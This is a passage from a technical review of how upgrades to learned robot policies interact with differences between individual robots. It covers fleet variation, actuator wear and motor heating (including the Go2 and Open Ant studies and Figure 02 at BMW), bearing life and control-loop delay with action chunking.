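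If a person's arm were blocking the hand, the same rule would make the robot push harder. If the hand cannot move and the policy keeps outputting the same movement, the published rule leaves W unchanged and adds 0.2 · W · Δp to b at every step. If b starts near zero, the command doubles after five steps, or a third of a second at 15 commands a second. After one second it is four times the original. These figures are calculated from the rule, not measured in a test, and a force limit elsewhere in the arm would normally cap the push. But anyone who adds such an adapter near people should test it with a blocked hand.

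A policy trained on many robots is less likely to depend on the errors of one. In an extreme example from the AgiBot study, a stool-assembly policy trained on human demonstrations succeeded in 63% of attempts on the two test robots. After further training with human corrections on a single robot, it succeeded in under 2%. With corrections from four robots, it reached 80%.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* can't show that the variety of hardware caused this result, because each robot collected data for the same length of time, so more robots also meant more data. The paper suggests that the single-robot policy may have overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

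Data pooled from several robots can also be inconsistent. Lee and colleagues trained policies on DROID, a public dataset collected on many units of the same Franka arm in different laboratories. On two tasks with a marker pen and a cup, the policy that predicted hand movements beat the one that predicted commands by 80 and 84 percentage points. If the same command moves different arms by different amounts, data from more robots will contain more contradictory examples. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, since DROID stores a slightly different type of command from the one used in the box task.

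Engineers can give every joint a controller that makes it respond like the simulated one, so they don't have to adapt the policy to each arm. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* does this with a program that runs 500 times a second on each motor's driver. The program calculates how the simulated joint would move, sends the current that should produce that motion, and corrects the remaining error. It also estimates disturbances such as friction and cancels them.

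The researchers had a seven-jointed arm trace a figure of eight and compared its hand position with the simulated one. The average error was 37 mm with the motor manufacturer's standard controller, 4.7 mm with a simple controller with hand-tuned gains, and 1.3 mm with the new controller. Most of the improvement over the standard controller therefore did not require the new method. On a single joint, the error fell by 96% with the new controller, to about 0.1 degrees. The researchers also used the method on a wheeled-legged robot that drove up a slope and a humanoid that walked forward.

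If every joint in a fleet closely followed the same joint model, units should differ little when running the same policy, but the study reports no comparison between two units of the same robot. The method also needs access to the motor drivers, which many commercial robots don't offer. It treats each joint's inertia as constant, which is acceptable for the highly geared motors in the study but not for the lightly geared ones in many agile robots.

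The current available to a motor is also limited. As friction grows, the controller uses more of that current to cancel it, which hides the change from the policy until the current reaches its limit. A worn joint that seemed normal could then suddenly become inadequate, perhaps on the first day the robot uses a faster motion mode. Engineers could get some warning by logging the estimated disturbance for each joint, since a steady rise would suggest wear.

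### Tests across units

Trajectory replay is the easiest check. Engineers record a movement on the laboratory's robot, send the same commands to other units, and measure how far each one strays from the recorded path. The movement in the Franka experiment lasts about 12 seconds at 15 commands a second, and the test needs no policy, objects or people. It would have revealed the difference between the two arms before anyone tried the box task. Engineers should measure the result with an outside camera, because the robot's own readings can hide calibration errors. Repeating the replay with a weight in the hand would show whether the units respond differently to load.

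Replay can't predict how a policy will react to the error, since a policy with cameras may correct it. The laboratory can test this with only its own robot by changing the gains, a simple form of fault injection. A policy that fails at 1.5 times the normal gains is probably too sensitive to release to a varied fleet.

Domain randomization can do something similar in simulation, as long as each joint's gain, friction and zero offset stay fixed within a run so that each run represents one robot. Engineers should list the results for each simulated robot and base the randomization ranges on measurements of real robots, such as the replay errors.

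Tests on robots that supplied no training data come closest to what happens in the field. Engineers should report each robot's result separately and run the old policy on the same robots for comparison.

Random selection helps estimate the fleet's average performance, but it can easily miss the worst robots. Some of the test units should therefore be the oldest, the most heavily used and those with the largest replay errors. Before each experiment, the model-town laboratory checks the car's assembly, calibration, sensors, motors, power and memory, and the car must pass before the run can start. This makes a benchmark fairer, but in a release test it would exclude the robots most likely to fail, unless the company also withholds the upgrade from any robot in the field that doesn't pass the same check.

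The robot that performs worst under one policy may not perform worst under the next. In the phone-charging test, robot 2 did worse than robot 1 under the old policy and better under the new one. A company should therefore choose its test robots again for each upgrade, including a few picked at random, rather than always relying on one robot known to perform badly.

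## Actuator wear and heat in experiments and at a BMW plant

Age may explain part of the difference between the two Franka arms, because a robot's joints warm up over minutes of use and wear over months. An upgrade that moves the robot harder speeds up both, and a hot or worn joint can make the upgraded robot behave in ways its tests did not show.

### How an actuator ages

A typical robot joint has a motor that spins fast with little torque, a gearbox that trades speed for torque, bearings that support the turning parts, and cables that cross the joint. Gear teeth slide against each other under load and lose material, which widens the gap between them, called backlash. When the joint reverses, the motor turns through this gap before the arm moves, and the teeth then meet with a knock that wears them further. Calibration can't remove the resulting position error as it would a constant offset,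 because the error's direction depends on which side of the gap the teeth rest on. Many robots also measure the joint's angle on the motor side of the gearbox, where this error can't be detected.

Friction often falls while new gears run in, then rises as the grease breaks down and collects metal particles. It also changes within a day because grease thins as it warms. Cables fatigue because every bend strains the copper strands, which break one by one. A cable may therefore lose contact only in certain positions long before it fails completely.

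Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, describe wear on a small four-legged research robot. Its feet developed holes, plastic gears wore down in a cheaper version, and fine dust from the wooden floor changed the grip of the feet. The robot also lost communication with its motors for brief moments, which the researchers traced to a power connector that seemed to lose contact when the robot shook.

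Simulators usually do not model wear. Some early policies for the Open Ant earned high simulated scores by jittering the feet rapidly. This did not work on the real robot, but a policy that walks well with a slight jitter could pass a simulated test and then wear out the gears, because the gear teeth knock together each time the motion reverses.

Some joints wear faster than others. The program that plans an arm's path usually looks for the least total joint movement, and it may use the same joint heavily every time. Li, Zeng and Li (2026), in *RUL-Aware RRT\**, added a penalty for using joints that are close to failure:

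cost = α Σ |Δq_j| + λ Σ γ_j |Δq_j| / RUL_j

Here Δq_j is how far joint j turns and RUL_j is its estimated remaining useful life. The weight γ_j also depends on the joint's condition, while α and λ balance a short path against an even spread of wear. In tests with a UR5, a six-jointed industrial arm, the first replacement of a critical motor came later with this planner than with the ordinary one. Conversely, an upgrade to the planning software could shift work onto a joint that is already worn, even if the arm moves no faster than before.

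### Why a short simulation misses heat

A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings is proportional to the current squared. A simple model treats the motor as one lump of metal that loses heat to the room:

P = kτ²

C · d(ΔT)/dt = P − G · ΔT

P is the heating power, τ the torque and k a constant of the motor. ΔT is how much hotter the motor is than the room, C is its heat capacity, and G is how fast it loses heat per degree. If the robot keeps doing the same work, the solution is

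ΔT(t) = (P/G) · (1 − e^(−t/t_c)), where t_c = C/G

The temperature rise approaches P/G and covers 63% of the way in one time constant, t_c.

Suppose a motor settles at 40 °C above room temperature and an upgrade requires 30% more torque. The motor then produces 1.3² = 1.69 times as much heat and settles at about 68 °C above room temperature. In a 25 °C room, it reaches 93 °C instead of 65 °C. Unitree's four-legged Go2 shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C.

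The 68 K figure is too low because copper's resistance rises by about 0.39% per degree. Including this effect gives about 76 K.

The extra torque can come from a modest increase in speed. When an arm follows the same path faster, the torque needed to accelerate it grows with the square of the speed. Moving 14% faster therefore requires 30% more of this torque, although the torque that holds the arm up against gravity stays the same.

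The motor has a time constant of 20 minutes, so a 20-second simulated episode covers only 1 − e^(−20/1200), or 1.7%, of its eventual temperature rise. The motor warms by 0.7 K under the old policy and 1.1 K under the new one, so even a simulator that calculated temperature perfectly would show a difference of less than half a degree.

A short test on the real robot can miss the problem too. After 20 minutes of the new motion, the motor in this example is at about 68 °C and seems fine, but it reaches 86 °C after about 47 minutes. Room temperature also matters. A motor that settles at 80 °C in a 20 °C laboratory would exceed the shutdown limit in a 27 °C warehouse, and a heatwave could stop a whole fleet on the same afternoon.

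### Training a Go2 to stay cool

Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, trained a policy to account for heat using short episodes. They scored the policy on the temperatures its gait would eventually produce, which can be calculated from about a second of walking.

They first built a thermal model of the Go2 with 13 parts, one for each of the 12 leg motors and one for the body. They fitted its 22 parameters to data from two runs of over four hours on one robot. They then tested the model on 21 other runs, which included a second robot, loads of up to 10 kg and different walking policies. Its average error was below 1 °C.

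When the temperatures stop changing, heating balances cooling in every part, which gives a set of 13 linear equations:

A · T_final = b, so T_final = A⁻¹ b

The matrix A describes how heat flows between the parts and into the air. The vector b contains the heat sources, which depend mainly on each joint's average squared torque and speed. Solving the equations takes microseconds, so the simulator can do it at every step. By the paper's estimate, an extra 10 W of heat warms a motor by only half a degree in 20 seconds but raises its final temperature by about 20 °C. The final temperature therefore gives a much clearer training signal.

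The penalty depends mostly on the hottest motors. Each predicted temperature becomes a number x, which is 0 at 40 °C or below and 1 at 80 °C, and the penalty is proportional to

( (1/12) Σ x_i²⁰ )^(1/20)

The high exponent makes the largest x dominate. This suits the problem because one overheated motor is enough to stop the robot, even if the other eleven are cool. The trained policy has learned a gait that produces less heat and spreads it better, though it never receives a temperature reading.

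Ségas and colleagues compared it on hardware with an ordinary learned policy that had no thermal penalty.

| Test on a real Go2 | Ordinary learned policy | Policy trained with the thermal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Flat floor, 5 kg load, 1 m/s | Overheated after 19 minutes (1.1 km) | Battery empty after 174 minutes (10.0 km) |
| Factory circuit with stairs, no load | Overheated after 111 minutes (25 laps) | Battery empty after 193 minutes (47 laps) |

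The ordinary policy was tested in a slightly cooler room both times, so room temperature does not explain the difference. It walked in a crouch, while the new policy kept the legs straighter, which takes less torque at the knee. With the 5 kg load, the ordinary policy used 244 W and the new policy used 142 W.

This problem barely showed up in simulated walking tests. On the most difficult terrain, every version of the policy avoided falls and body collisions in at least 99.7% of runs, but each run was scored for five seconds. A company that judged the ordinary policy by those runs would have released a robot that could carry a parcel for only 19 minutes.

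The hardware results probably overstate how much the thermal model contributes. Ségas and colleagues also trained a version with a simple penalty on squared torque. In simulation with a 5 kg load and a 30 °C room, the hottest motor would eventually reach 131 °C under the ordinary policy, 80 °C with the torque penalty and 72 °C with the thermal penalty. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require a thermal model. However, the paper reports no endurance run with the torque-penalty version, which would have had little margin. The real robot's gait with the load implied a final temperature 4.6 °C higher than in simulation. Each endurance result also comes from a single run.

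The new gait had a small drawback, as it followed speed commands on stairs 18–19% less accurately in simulation. An alternative is to give the policy the robot's motor temperatures directly. Ségas and colleagues cite a study in which this let a smaller robot carry 3 kg for 27 minutes instead of 7, but the robot tended to adopt cautious postures even when its motors were cool.

Engineers could also use a thermal model like this to test upgrades before release. They would simulate the old and new policies for 40 seconds each, calculate the final temperatures for the heaviest load and warmest room, and reject an upgrade that leaves too little margin. They would still need one long run on hardware to confirm the prediction.

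### The Go2-W field trials

The Go2-W is a version of the same robot with wheels instead of feet. Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues wanted it to complete a 2.8 km route through Tsukuba, Japan. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (2026) reports that, with the manufacturer's controller, the robot overheated after 36 minutes on one day and 26 minutes on the next. The rear-left hip motor had reached 86 °C on the first day.

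The robot's wheels cannot steer. As it drove straight, its legs gradually spread outwards and the hip motors had to work harder. The legs returned to their normal position only when the robot lifted its feet to turn. Matsuzawa and colleagues trained a new policy that also lifts the feet regularly on straight sections. The robot then completed the route six times, driving for over an hour each time, and no motor exceeded 68 °C.

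The successful runs took place in December at 7–13 °C and the failures in October at 25–27 °C, so the weather must have helped. But the researchers also compared the two controllers at the same outdoor temperature of about 28 °C. With the manufacturer's controller, the robot overheated after 34 minutes. With the new policy, its temperature levelled off at around 60 °C, and it was still running when the test ended after 51 minutes.

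The new policy kept the robot cool by moving much of the work from the hip motors to the thigh motors, which lose heat more easily because they are outside the body. In the 28 °C test, mean squared torque per hip motor fell from 20.5 to 7.8 N²m², but the sum over the four types of joint rose by 15%. A comparison of total effort alone would therefore have ranked the overheating controller higher.

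A small test area could also have hidden the fault, because a robot that turns every few metres keeps resetting its hips. It gets no such relief on a long, straight pavement. Engineers should therefore test the robot on the longest straight section it will meet in service.

Matsuzawa and colleagues had another policy that could climb steps of up to 24 cm, but it heated the joints much like the manufacturer's controller. They used it only on the stairs and switched policies at locations set in advance. If the robot received the climbing policy as a general upgrade, it could reach more places but would probably have to stop sooner.

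In the last of the six runs, the robot's wheels became entangled with another robot's, and the motor temperature rose sharply as the robot tried to get free. A blocked joint puts a heavy thermal load on the motor because the motor produces full torque without moving.

### The Open Ant stall test

Lupu and colleagues deliberately loaded the Open Ant until its joints could not move, commanded the motors to keep pushing, and recorded the temperatures for an hour. In the cheaper Lite version, a knee motor reached its 72 °C limit and shut down after about 30 minutes. The standard version, which has stronger motors with an 80 °C limit, performed better, and heat sinks kept its motors below that limit. Heat sinks barely helped the Lite, probably because its plastic motor housings trap the heat.

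A short calculation could have predicted the weakness. With two legs on the ground in a demanding posture, the Lite's knee needs about 0.54 Nm of torque, but its motor has a nominal rating of 0.28 Nm. At 1.9 times its rating, the motor produces about 3.7 times as much heat as it would at the rated torque. The standard version's knee needs 0.66 Nm, and its motor is rated for 0.82 Nm.

The Lite can walk for longer than the 30 minutes in the stall test, because a walking robot constantly shifts its weight from leg to leg. It completed five training runs of 80 minutes each. The stall test is still useful for comparing designs and for finding out what happens if an upgraded robot gets stuck and keeps pushing.

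### What extra load does to a bearing

Heat disappears when the robot rests, but wear accumulates. Engineers estimate the life of a ball bearing with a cubic law:

L₁₀ = (C_r / F)³ million revolutions

F is the load, and C_r is the load rating in the manufacturer's catalogue (unrelated to the heat capacity C above). L₁₀ is the life that 90% of such bearings reach before their surfaces start to break up from fatigue. Manufacturers of strain-wave gears, which are common in robot arms, rate the bearing inside the gear the same way.

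If an upgrade raises the load on a bearing by 30%, the bearing's life falls to (1/1.3)³, or about 46%, of what it was. A bearing that would have lasted four years lasts less than two if the robot makes the same number of movements each day. If the robot also moves 14% faster and works the same hours, the bearing turns more often and lasts 40% as long as it would have before the upgrade.

Short bursts of heavy load cause more heat and wear than the average load suggests. If the load doubles during 10% of the movement and is otherwise unchanged, the average load rises by 10%. Heating grows with the square of the load, so it rises by 30% (0.9 + 0.1 × 2² = 1.3). Bearing wear grows with the cube, so it rises by 70% (0.9 + 0.1 × 2³ = 1.7), and the bearing lasts 59% as long. An upgrade that adds a few violent movements could therefore shorten a robot's life without raising its average load much.

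The cubic law also makes accelerated life tests possible. Doubling the load cuts a bearing's expected life to one eighth, so engineers can reproduce 8,000 hours of wear in 1,000.

The shortcut doesn't work when the higher load causes a different kind of failure. Doubling the torque of a complete joint produces four times the heat, so a motor that normally settles at 40 K above room temperature would heat up towards 160 K above it. The motor would shut down or burn out long before the bearing wore out, and engineers would learn nothing about the bearing. They can avoid this by cooling the motor or by driving the gearbox with a larger motor. Too much load can also dent the bearing balls, squeeze out the grease or snap a gear tooth that would otherwise have worn slowly.

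Other parts need different tests from ball bearings. Gear teeth follow different laws, cable life depends largely on the number and sharpness of the bends, and grease ages even when the robot stands still. Most bearings last far longer than their L₁₀ life, so one successful test provides little evidence, and engineers need to test several bearings to find out when the weaker ones fail.

### Running a new policy on hot or worn joints

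Heat may worsen a robot's performance well before the robot shuts down. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, Sagar and Senanayake (2026) trained a policy in simulation to lift an object and ran it on the SO-101, a low-cost arm. With its motors below 45 °C, the arm succeeded in all 20 attempts. After working under load until its shoulder was above 50 °C, it succeeded in 15 of 20. With both the shoulder and the wrist above 50 °C, it succeeded in 14.

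The same policy ran in all three conditions, and testing it only on a cool arm would have given a perfect score. With only 20 attempts per condition, the evidence of a real effect is moderate. A difference as large as the first would occur by chance about one time in twenty, and one as large as the second about one time in fifty.

Sagar and Senanayake also tested a program that uses each motor's temperature, current and voltage to adjust the commands. It raised the number of successes to 17 of 20 attempts in each of the two hot conditions. This improvement of two or three attempts could easily be chance, and stronger commands may also heat the motors further.

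Some evidence suggests similar effects over weeks. Sagar and Senanayake report that OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that takes in images and written instructions, succeeded much less often on a two-armed robot when its developers retested it several weeks after training. The developers attributed the drop to wear in a few joints.

But a robot's performance does not have to decline within weeks. *AutoEval* (2025) describes two WidowX arms that test policies around the clock. When the researchers re-evaluated one policy after two months, its successes on three tasks changed from 39, 48 and 4 out of 50 to 40, 46 and 1. They saw minimal ageing, which they attribute partly to limits on joint force. The arms also rest for 20 minutes every six hours to let the motors cool. The old reliability record would no longer apply after an upgrade that raised the force limits or removed the breaks.

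Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, studied how to prepare a policy for weak joints. They gave each simulated joint a health value h between 0 and 1 and multiplied its commands by that value:

executed command = h × policy's command

A joint with h = 0.5 carries out half of each command, and a joint with h = 0 does not respond. The researchers compared three policies. The first trained only with healthy joints and the second with randomly weakened ones. The third trained with the same weakened joints but also received an estimate of each joint's health. A second network, HealthNet, produced this estimate from the commands and sensor readings of the last ten steps. HealthNet learned from the true health values during training but did not receive them in the tests.

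The table shows results for five of the eleven tasks, all with weakened joints and averaged over three training runs.

| Simulated task | Trained with healthy joints | Trained with weakened joints | Weakened joints and health estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 walking on flat ground (score) | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Two-legged Cassie walking on flat ground (score) | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Simple two-legged walker, running (score) | 237 | 267 | 370 |
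| Robot arm stacking cubes (success) | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Robot arm opening a drawer (success) | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |

Training with randomly weakened joints usually helped a little, but adding an estimate of each joint's health brought a larger gain on all eleven tasks. A policy without this information has to use one way of moving that is tolerable for every combination of weak joints. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the separate estimates with a single number for the robot's overall health, performance fell to 82% of the full method's. Without any health input, it fell to 75%.

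Sagar and Senanayake found similar results in simulation. Across seven kinds of motor stress, domain randomization did no better on average than their original policy, while using motor readings to correct commands raised success by 18 percentage points. The test favoured their method because it had trained on the same relation between temperature and lost strength. When they changed the relation, the gain fell to 6 points, which could have been due to chance.

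Zhang and colleagues report no results on hardware and leave that to future work. Their comparison is also confounded because HealthNet used ten past steps that the second policy apparently did not receive, so some of the benefit may come from memory. They model wear by multiplying a command by a constant, which is crude because it leaves out backlash, extra friction and delay. The largest gains came from robots with six to eight weak joints out of twelve, a state in which a real robot should be under repair. With only one or two weak joints, the score still rose by 37% for the Go2 and 42% for Cassie compared with the policy trained on healthy joints.

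The effect of a weak joint also depends on which joint it is, and an average over all joints would hide this. *Health-Conditioned Vision-Language-Action Models for Malfunction-Aware Robot Control* (2026) reports that a simulated arm succeeded in 97.5% of attempts when healthy. Weakening the fourth joint made no difference at any level tested, but even slight restrictions on two joints near the base caused the policy to fail.

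Developers can test for the effects of wear before release by injecting faults. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) does this with RoboStress, a set of simulated tests with aged joints, aged transmissions, heavy loads and gradual heating, each at five levels of severity. Under heavy loads, the policy that the study had adapted to such errors had a success rate of 84.3% at the mildest level and 56.8% at the most severe. Performance fell most on long tasks because small errors added up.

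An engineering team could run the old and new policies through the same tests and compare them joint by joint, since the new policy may depend on a joint that the old one hardly used. For a hardware test, the team could fit a worn gearbox from a field robot to the laboratory robot. The team should also repeat the normal release tests at the end of a long shift, while the motors are hot.

### Figure 02 at the BMW plant

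Figure, a US company that makes humanoid robots, deployed its Figure 02 model at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. The robot picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture for welding. It had about two seconds to place them within 5 mm of their target positions.

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of operation, over 90,000 parts loaded and ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. BMW Group gives matching figures for the hours, parts and shifts. It adds that movements trained in the laboratory transferred faster than expected to stable shift work, but it does not mention hardware failures.

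Figure identifies the forearm as the robot's most common point of hardware failure. The forearm fits three directions of movement into a small space and is hard to keep cool. It also contained a circuit board that passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors. For the next model, Figure 03, the company removed this board and the moving cables. Each wrist motor controller now communicates directly with the main computer.

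The redesign suggests that the cables or the board caused trouble, but Figure does not say which part failed or why. Cable fatigue, heat, a loose connector and a design fault are all possible, so the redesign is not clear evidence of wear. Figure may also have had other reasons for removing the parts, since it says the new design is simpler and easier to cool.

Figure says there were minimal hardware failures in the 1,250 hours but gives no count, so the failure rate can't be calculated. Even zero failures would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one every 417 hours, or roughly one every eight weeks on the plant's schedule. Figure also does not say how many robots shared the hours, so the oldest forearm may have worked for much less than 1,250.

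Simulation would have been a poor way to find this weakness, because standard robot simulators do not model cables breaking or circuit boards overheating. A bench test could have come closer. Engineers would mount several complete forearms on a rig, attach weights equal to the real parts, and repeat the loading movement day and night while checking for lost messages. If the wrist bends five times for each part, 90,000 parts mean 450,000 bends. At one bend every four seconds, the rig would complete them in about three weeks. The test does not need a higher load because it saves time by removing the pauses between movements, but the engineers would have to keep the forearms at their normal working temperature.

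The new wrist would need the same test. Figure removed the old parts from Figure 03's design, but Figure 02's hours at Spartanburg provide little evidence of how long the replacements will last.

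## Communication delay and jitter when large policies control robots

The circuit board that Figure removed from its robot's forearm was one link in a chain that runs from the cameras to the motors. Each link adds some delay, and together they make up the robot's latency:

τ_total = τ_sensing + τ_network + τ_inference + τ_bus + τ_driver

Here τ_sensing is the time to take and prepare a camera image, τ_network is the travel time to and from the computer that runs the policy, and τ_inference is the time the policy takes to calculate its commands. The bus that carries commands to the joints adds τ_bus, and the electronics that power each motor add τ_driver. Aljalbout and colleagues put τ_driver at hundreds of microseconds, so it hardly matters in a robot with a large policy.

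In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) measured much of this chain on robots at Physical Intelligence, a US company that develops robot policies. The policy ran on a separate workstation connected by cable to the robot's computer. The table gives the average delay and standard deviation over 50 calls to the policy.

| Part of the delay | Mobile robot | Stationary robot |
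|---|---|---|
| Running the policy | 96.9 ± 0.2 ms | 97.4 ± 0.3 ms |
| Network | 21.2 ± 3.1 ms | 6.9 ± 2.4 ms |
| Resizing camera images | 11.2 ± 5.0 ms | 1.4 ± 0.3 ms |
| Other | 9.7 ± 3.2 ms | 3.0 ± 0.7 ms |
| Total | 139.0 ± 6.7 ms | 108.8 ± 2.3 ms |

Running the policy accounts for 70% of the mobile robot's delay but almost none of its jitter. Resizing the images takes 11 ms but causes 56% of the variance in the delay. The mobile robot resized images on a small portable computer, while the stationary robot had a desktop machine. A faster policy would shorten the mobile robot's delay without reducing its jitter.

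### Why delay can make a robot unstable

A control loop measures an error, corrects it and measures again. If the error swings back and forth f times a second, a delay of τ seconds makes the correction lag by

phase lag = 360 · f · τ degrees

A correction that arrives half a cycle late, or 180 degrees out of 360, pushes the joint in the direction it is already moving and makes the swing larger.

The loop corrects slow errors more strongly than fast ones. The crossover is the frequency at which the correction is as strong as the error. The margin is how much extra lag the loop can take at the crossover before its corrections start to amplify the oscillation.

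A control loop with a crossover frequency of 3 Hz and a phase margin of 60 degrees stays stable only if the delay is below 60 / (360 × 3) seconds, or about 56 ms. A delay of 20 ms reduces the margin by 22 degrees, leaving 38. A delay of 60 ms reduces it by 65 degrees, which makes the loop unstable, and the joint oscillates more and more until it reaches some limit.

An upgrade that makes the robot respond faster can make the same delay dangerous. If the crossover frequency rises to 6 Hz and the phase margin stays at 60 degrees, the longest delay the control loop can tolerate falls to 28 ms. A steady 40 ms delay that left the robot stable before the upgrade would then make it unstable.

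A large policy usually doesn't control the motors this directly. It sends target positions, and a small controller close to the motors handles the fast corrections with very little delay. But the slower loop through the cameras would still need a crossover frequency below about 1.2 Hz, given the mobile robot's delay of 139 ms and a margin of 60 degrees. This is a rough guide, because the formula assumes a simple, continuous controller.

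Engineers can allow for a constant delay by slowing the control loop down or by calculating where the robot will be when the command arrives. Jitter is harder to handle because nobody knows how long the next message will take. Engineers can hold every message until a fixed deadline, which makes the delay constant but longer, though messages that miss the deadline still cause problems.

*JitterVLA* (Ogunwoye, Seyidov et al., 2026) compared fixed and varying delays by sending identical commands to a simple simulated mass. The study measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which is high when a robot moves abruptly. With fixed delays of 0, 200 and 400 ms, the highest jerk values stayed at about 534 m/s³. When the delays varied with a spread of 200 ms, they rose to 623 m/s³. The commands were fixed in advance, so the test could not show the instability that a constant delay causes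 when a robot reacts to its own errors.

### Joining one block of actions to the next

Black and colleagues used π0.5, the policy that lifted the box in the Franka experiment. The policy outputs actions in blocks of 50, called action chunks, and the robot carries out one action every 20 ms. A chunk therefore covers one second, but the robot normally switches to a new one after about half a second so that it can use newer camera images.

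The simplest method is to stop the arm while the policy calculates the next block. In these experiments the arm moved for half a second and then paused for about 90 ms, so it stood still roughly 15% of the time. An extra 200 ms of delay would raise that share to 37%.

The robot can avoid pausing between blocks of actions by requesting the next block while it is still moving. However, the new block may follow a different path from the old one. Suppose the old block takes the hand over an obstacle and the new block takes it underneath. If the robot switches halfway, the hand jerks from one path to the other. Averaging the two blocks makes the change gentler but can send the hand straight into the obstacle.

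Real-time chunking, the method that Black and colleagues developed, fixes the actions that the robot will carry out before the new block arrives. The policy then fills in the rest to match, much as photo software fills in a missing part of a picture. Later actions from the old block also guide the new one, with weights that fall towards zero:

W_i = 1 for i < d

W_i = c_i · (e^(c_i) − 1) / (e − 1) for d ≤ i < H − s, where c_i = (H − s − i) / (H − s − d + 1)

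W_i = 0 for i ≥ H − s

Here i is the action's position in the new block, counting from 0, and d is the expected delay in steps of 20 ms. H is the length of the block, and s is the number of actions the robot has carried out since the last request. With H = 50, s = 25 and d = 6, the first six actions are fixed. The weight is 0.88 for the seventh action, 0.19 for the sixteenth and almost zero for the twenty-fifth. The last 25 actions are unconstrained.

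The method needs no retraining. π0.5 refines random numbers into a block of actions in five steps, and the method nudges each step towards the old actions. This extra work raises the policy's computing time from 76 to 97 ms.

The algorithm has to estimate the delay d before the actual delay can be measured, so it uses the longest of the last ten delays. If delays vary randomly around a steady level, the next one will exceed all of the last ten at most once in 11 calls on average, usually by very little. A sudden network stall is more serious because the robot has only 25 actions left when it requests a new block, and it runs out after half a second. The published algorithm has no fallback for this case.

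### The experiments with injected delay

Black and colleagues tested the method on a robot with two six-jointed arms. The six tasks were lighting a candle with a match, plugging in both ends of an Ethernet cable, folding a shirt, folding crumpled laundry, making a bed and putting dishes in a sink. The last two tasks used a mobile robot. They added 0, 100 or 200 ms to the normal delay and ran each task ten times per method and delay, totaling 480 runs and 28 hours of robot time.

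The study compared real-time chunking against three alternatives: pausing between blocks, averaging overlapping blocks at the normal update rate, and averaging them while requesting new blocks as often as possible. The main measure was throughput, the share of a task completed divided by the time taken.

With real-time chunking, throughput did not fall at either added delay, whereas with pauses it fell steadily as the delay grew. The robot also finished tasks sooner with real-time chunking even after the researchers subtracted the pauses, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes. Real-time chunking had a clear advantage in lighting the candle, the only task the robot could not retry.

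Both averaging methods worked at the normal delay. With an extra 100 or 200 ms, the arms oscillated strongly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop, an automatic safety halt. The paper does not isolate the cause of the oscillation, but a company using either method could have caused the same failure just by installing a policy that took 100 ms longer to run.

A simulation that included delay could have given some warning. In 12 simulated tasks involving throwing, catching and balancing, averaging performed poorly even without delay, and real-time chunking was the most robust to increasing delay. Black and colleagues built these tasks because most standard simulated tasks include little fast motion.

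The hardware results apply to arms that can safely hold still while they wait. The researchers added a fixed delay, so the experiment provides little evidence about jitter. Throughput does not measure how hard an arm would hit something.

### Smooth motion can still be late

Later methods reduce the computation needed to join blocks or try to compensate for old information. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated the delay during training, so the policy learned to continue from actions already fixed. This removed the extra computation and cut average latency from 135 to 108 ms. On two real tasks, building a cardboard box and making espresso, the new version matched the original's success and speed. In simulation, it did better when the delay was two steps or longer.

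Training a policy on randomly varied delays is a form of domain randomization, and engineers still have to choose the range in advance. The training for the real tasks covered delays of up to 200 ms, so a network stall of 400 ms would fall outside that range.

*Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) notes that neither version explicitly accounts for how the robot moves during the calculation. VLASH, a method from late 2025, calculates where the robot will be when the new block takes over and gives the policy that position. *FutureRTC* (2026) also predicts what the robot's sensors will report by then. These predictions may work well for the robot's own motion, but they can't include a person who walked into view after the last image.

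*What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) describes how DynamicVLA discards actions that are out of date when they arrive. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) warns that even consistent predictions don't guarantee a motion the robot can carry out, so the commands may need further processing before they reach the motors.

*FASTER* (2026) argues that work on real-time policies has concentrated on smooth joins between blocks of actions and often neglected reaction time. With the settings used in the first real-time chunking experiments, if something changes just after the camera takes an image, the robot may wait 0.5 seconds before it requests another block and a further 0.12 seconds before that block takes over. That adds up to 0.62 seconds, or 0.82 seconds with the extra 200 ms of delay. The robot still moves smoothly, but it needs more distance from people because it reacts late.

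*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of delay on simulated tasks with moving objects. The tests used π0.5 with pauses between blocks, and each was run 200 times. When the robot had to place a bowl on a plate moving at 0.1 m/s, a delay of 100 ms cut success from 71.5% to 40.5%. When it had to pick up a bowl from a moving cabinet, success fell only from 86.5% to 74.0%.

Placing the bowl requires more precision because it has to land within a zone about 3 cm wide, and the plate moves 2 cm during an extra 200 ms. When the target hardly moved, even a 200 ms delay changed success by only a few percentage points. Many popular simulated benchmarks use stationary objects, so a slow policy takes longer but gets almost the same score.

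A remedy for delay may also stop working when a company changes the policy. Wen and colleagues tested a robot with a 200 ms delay on dropping an item into a moving basket. Keeping the arm moving while the policy computed raised π0.5's success rate from 48.5% to 81.5%, but raised that of GR00T N1.7, another large policy, only from 30% to 32%.

### What an upgrade does to the delay

Upgraded robots often use larger policies, which usually take longer to run. Black and colleagues report that just the first stage of π0, a policy with 3 billion parameters, takes 46 ms, and that a version of the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA that its developers had optimized for speed takes 321 ms. The comparison is inexact because the two policies ran on different graphics processors.

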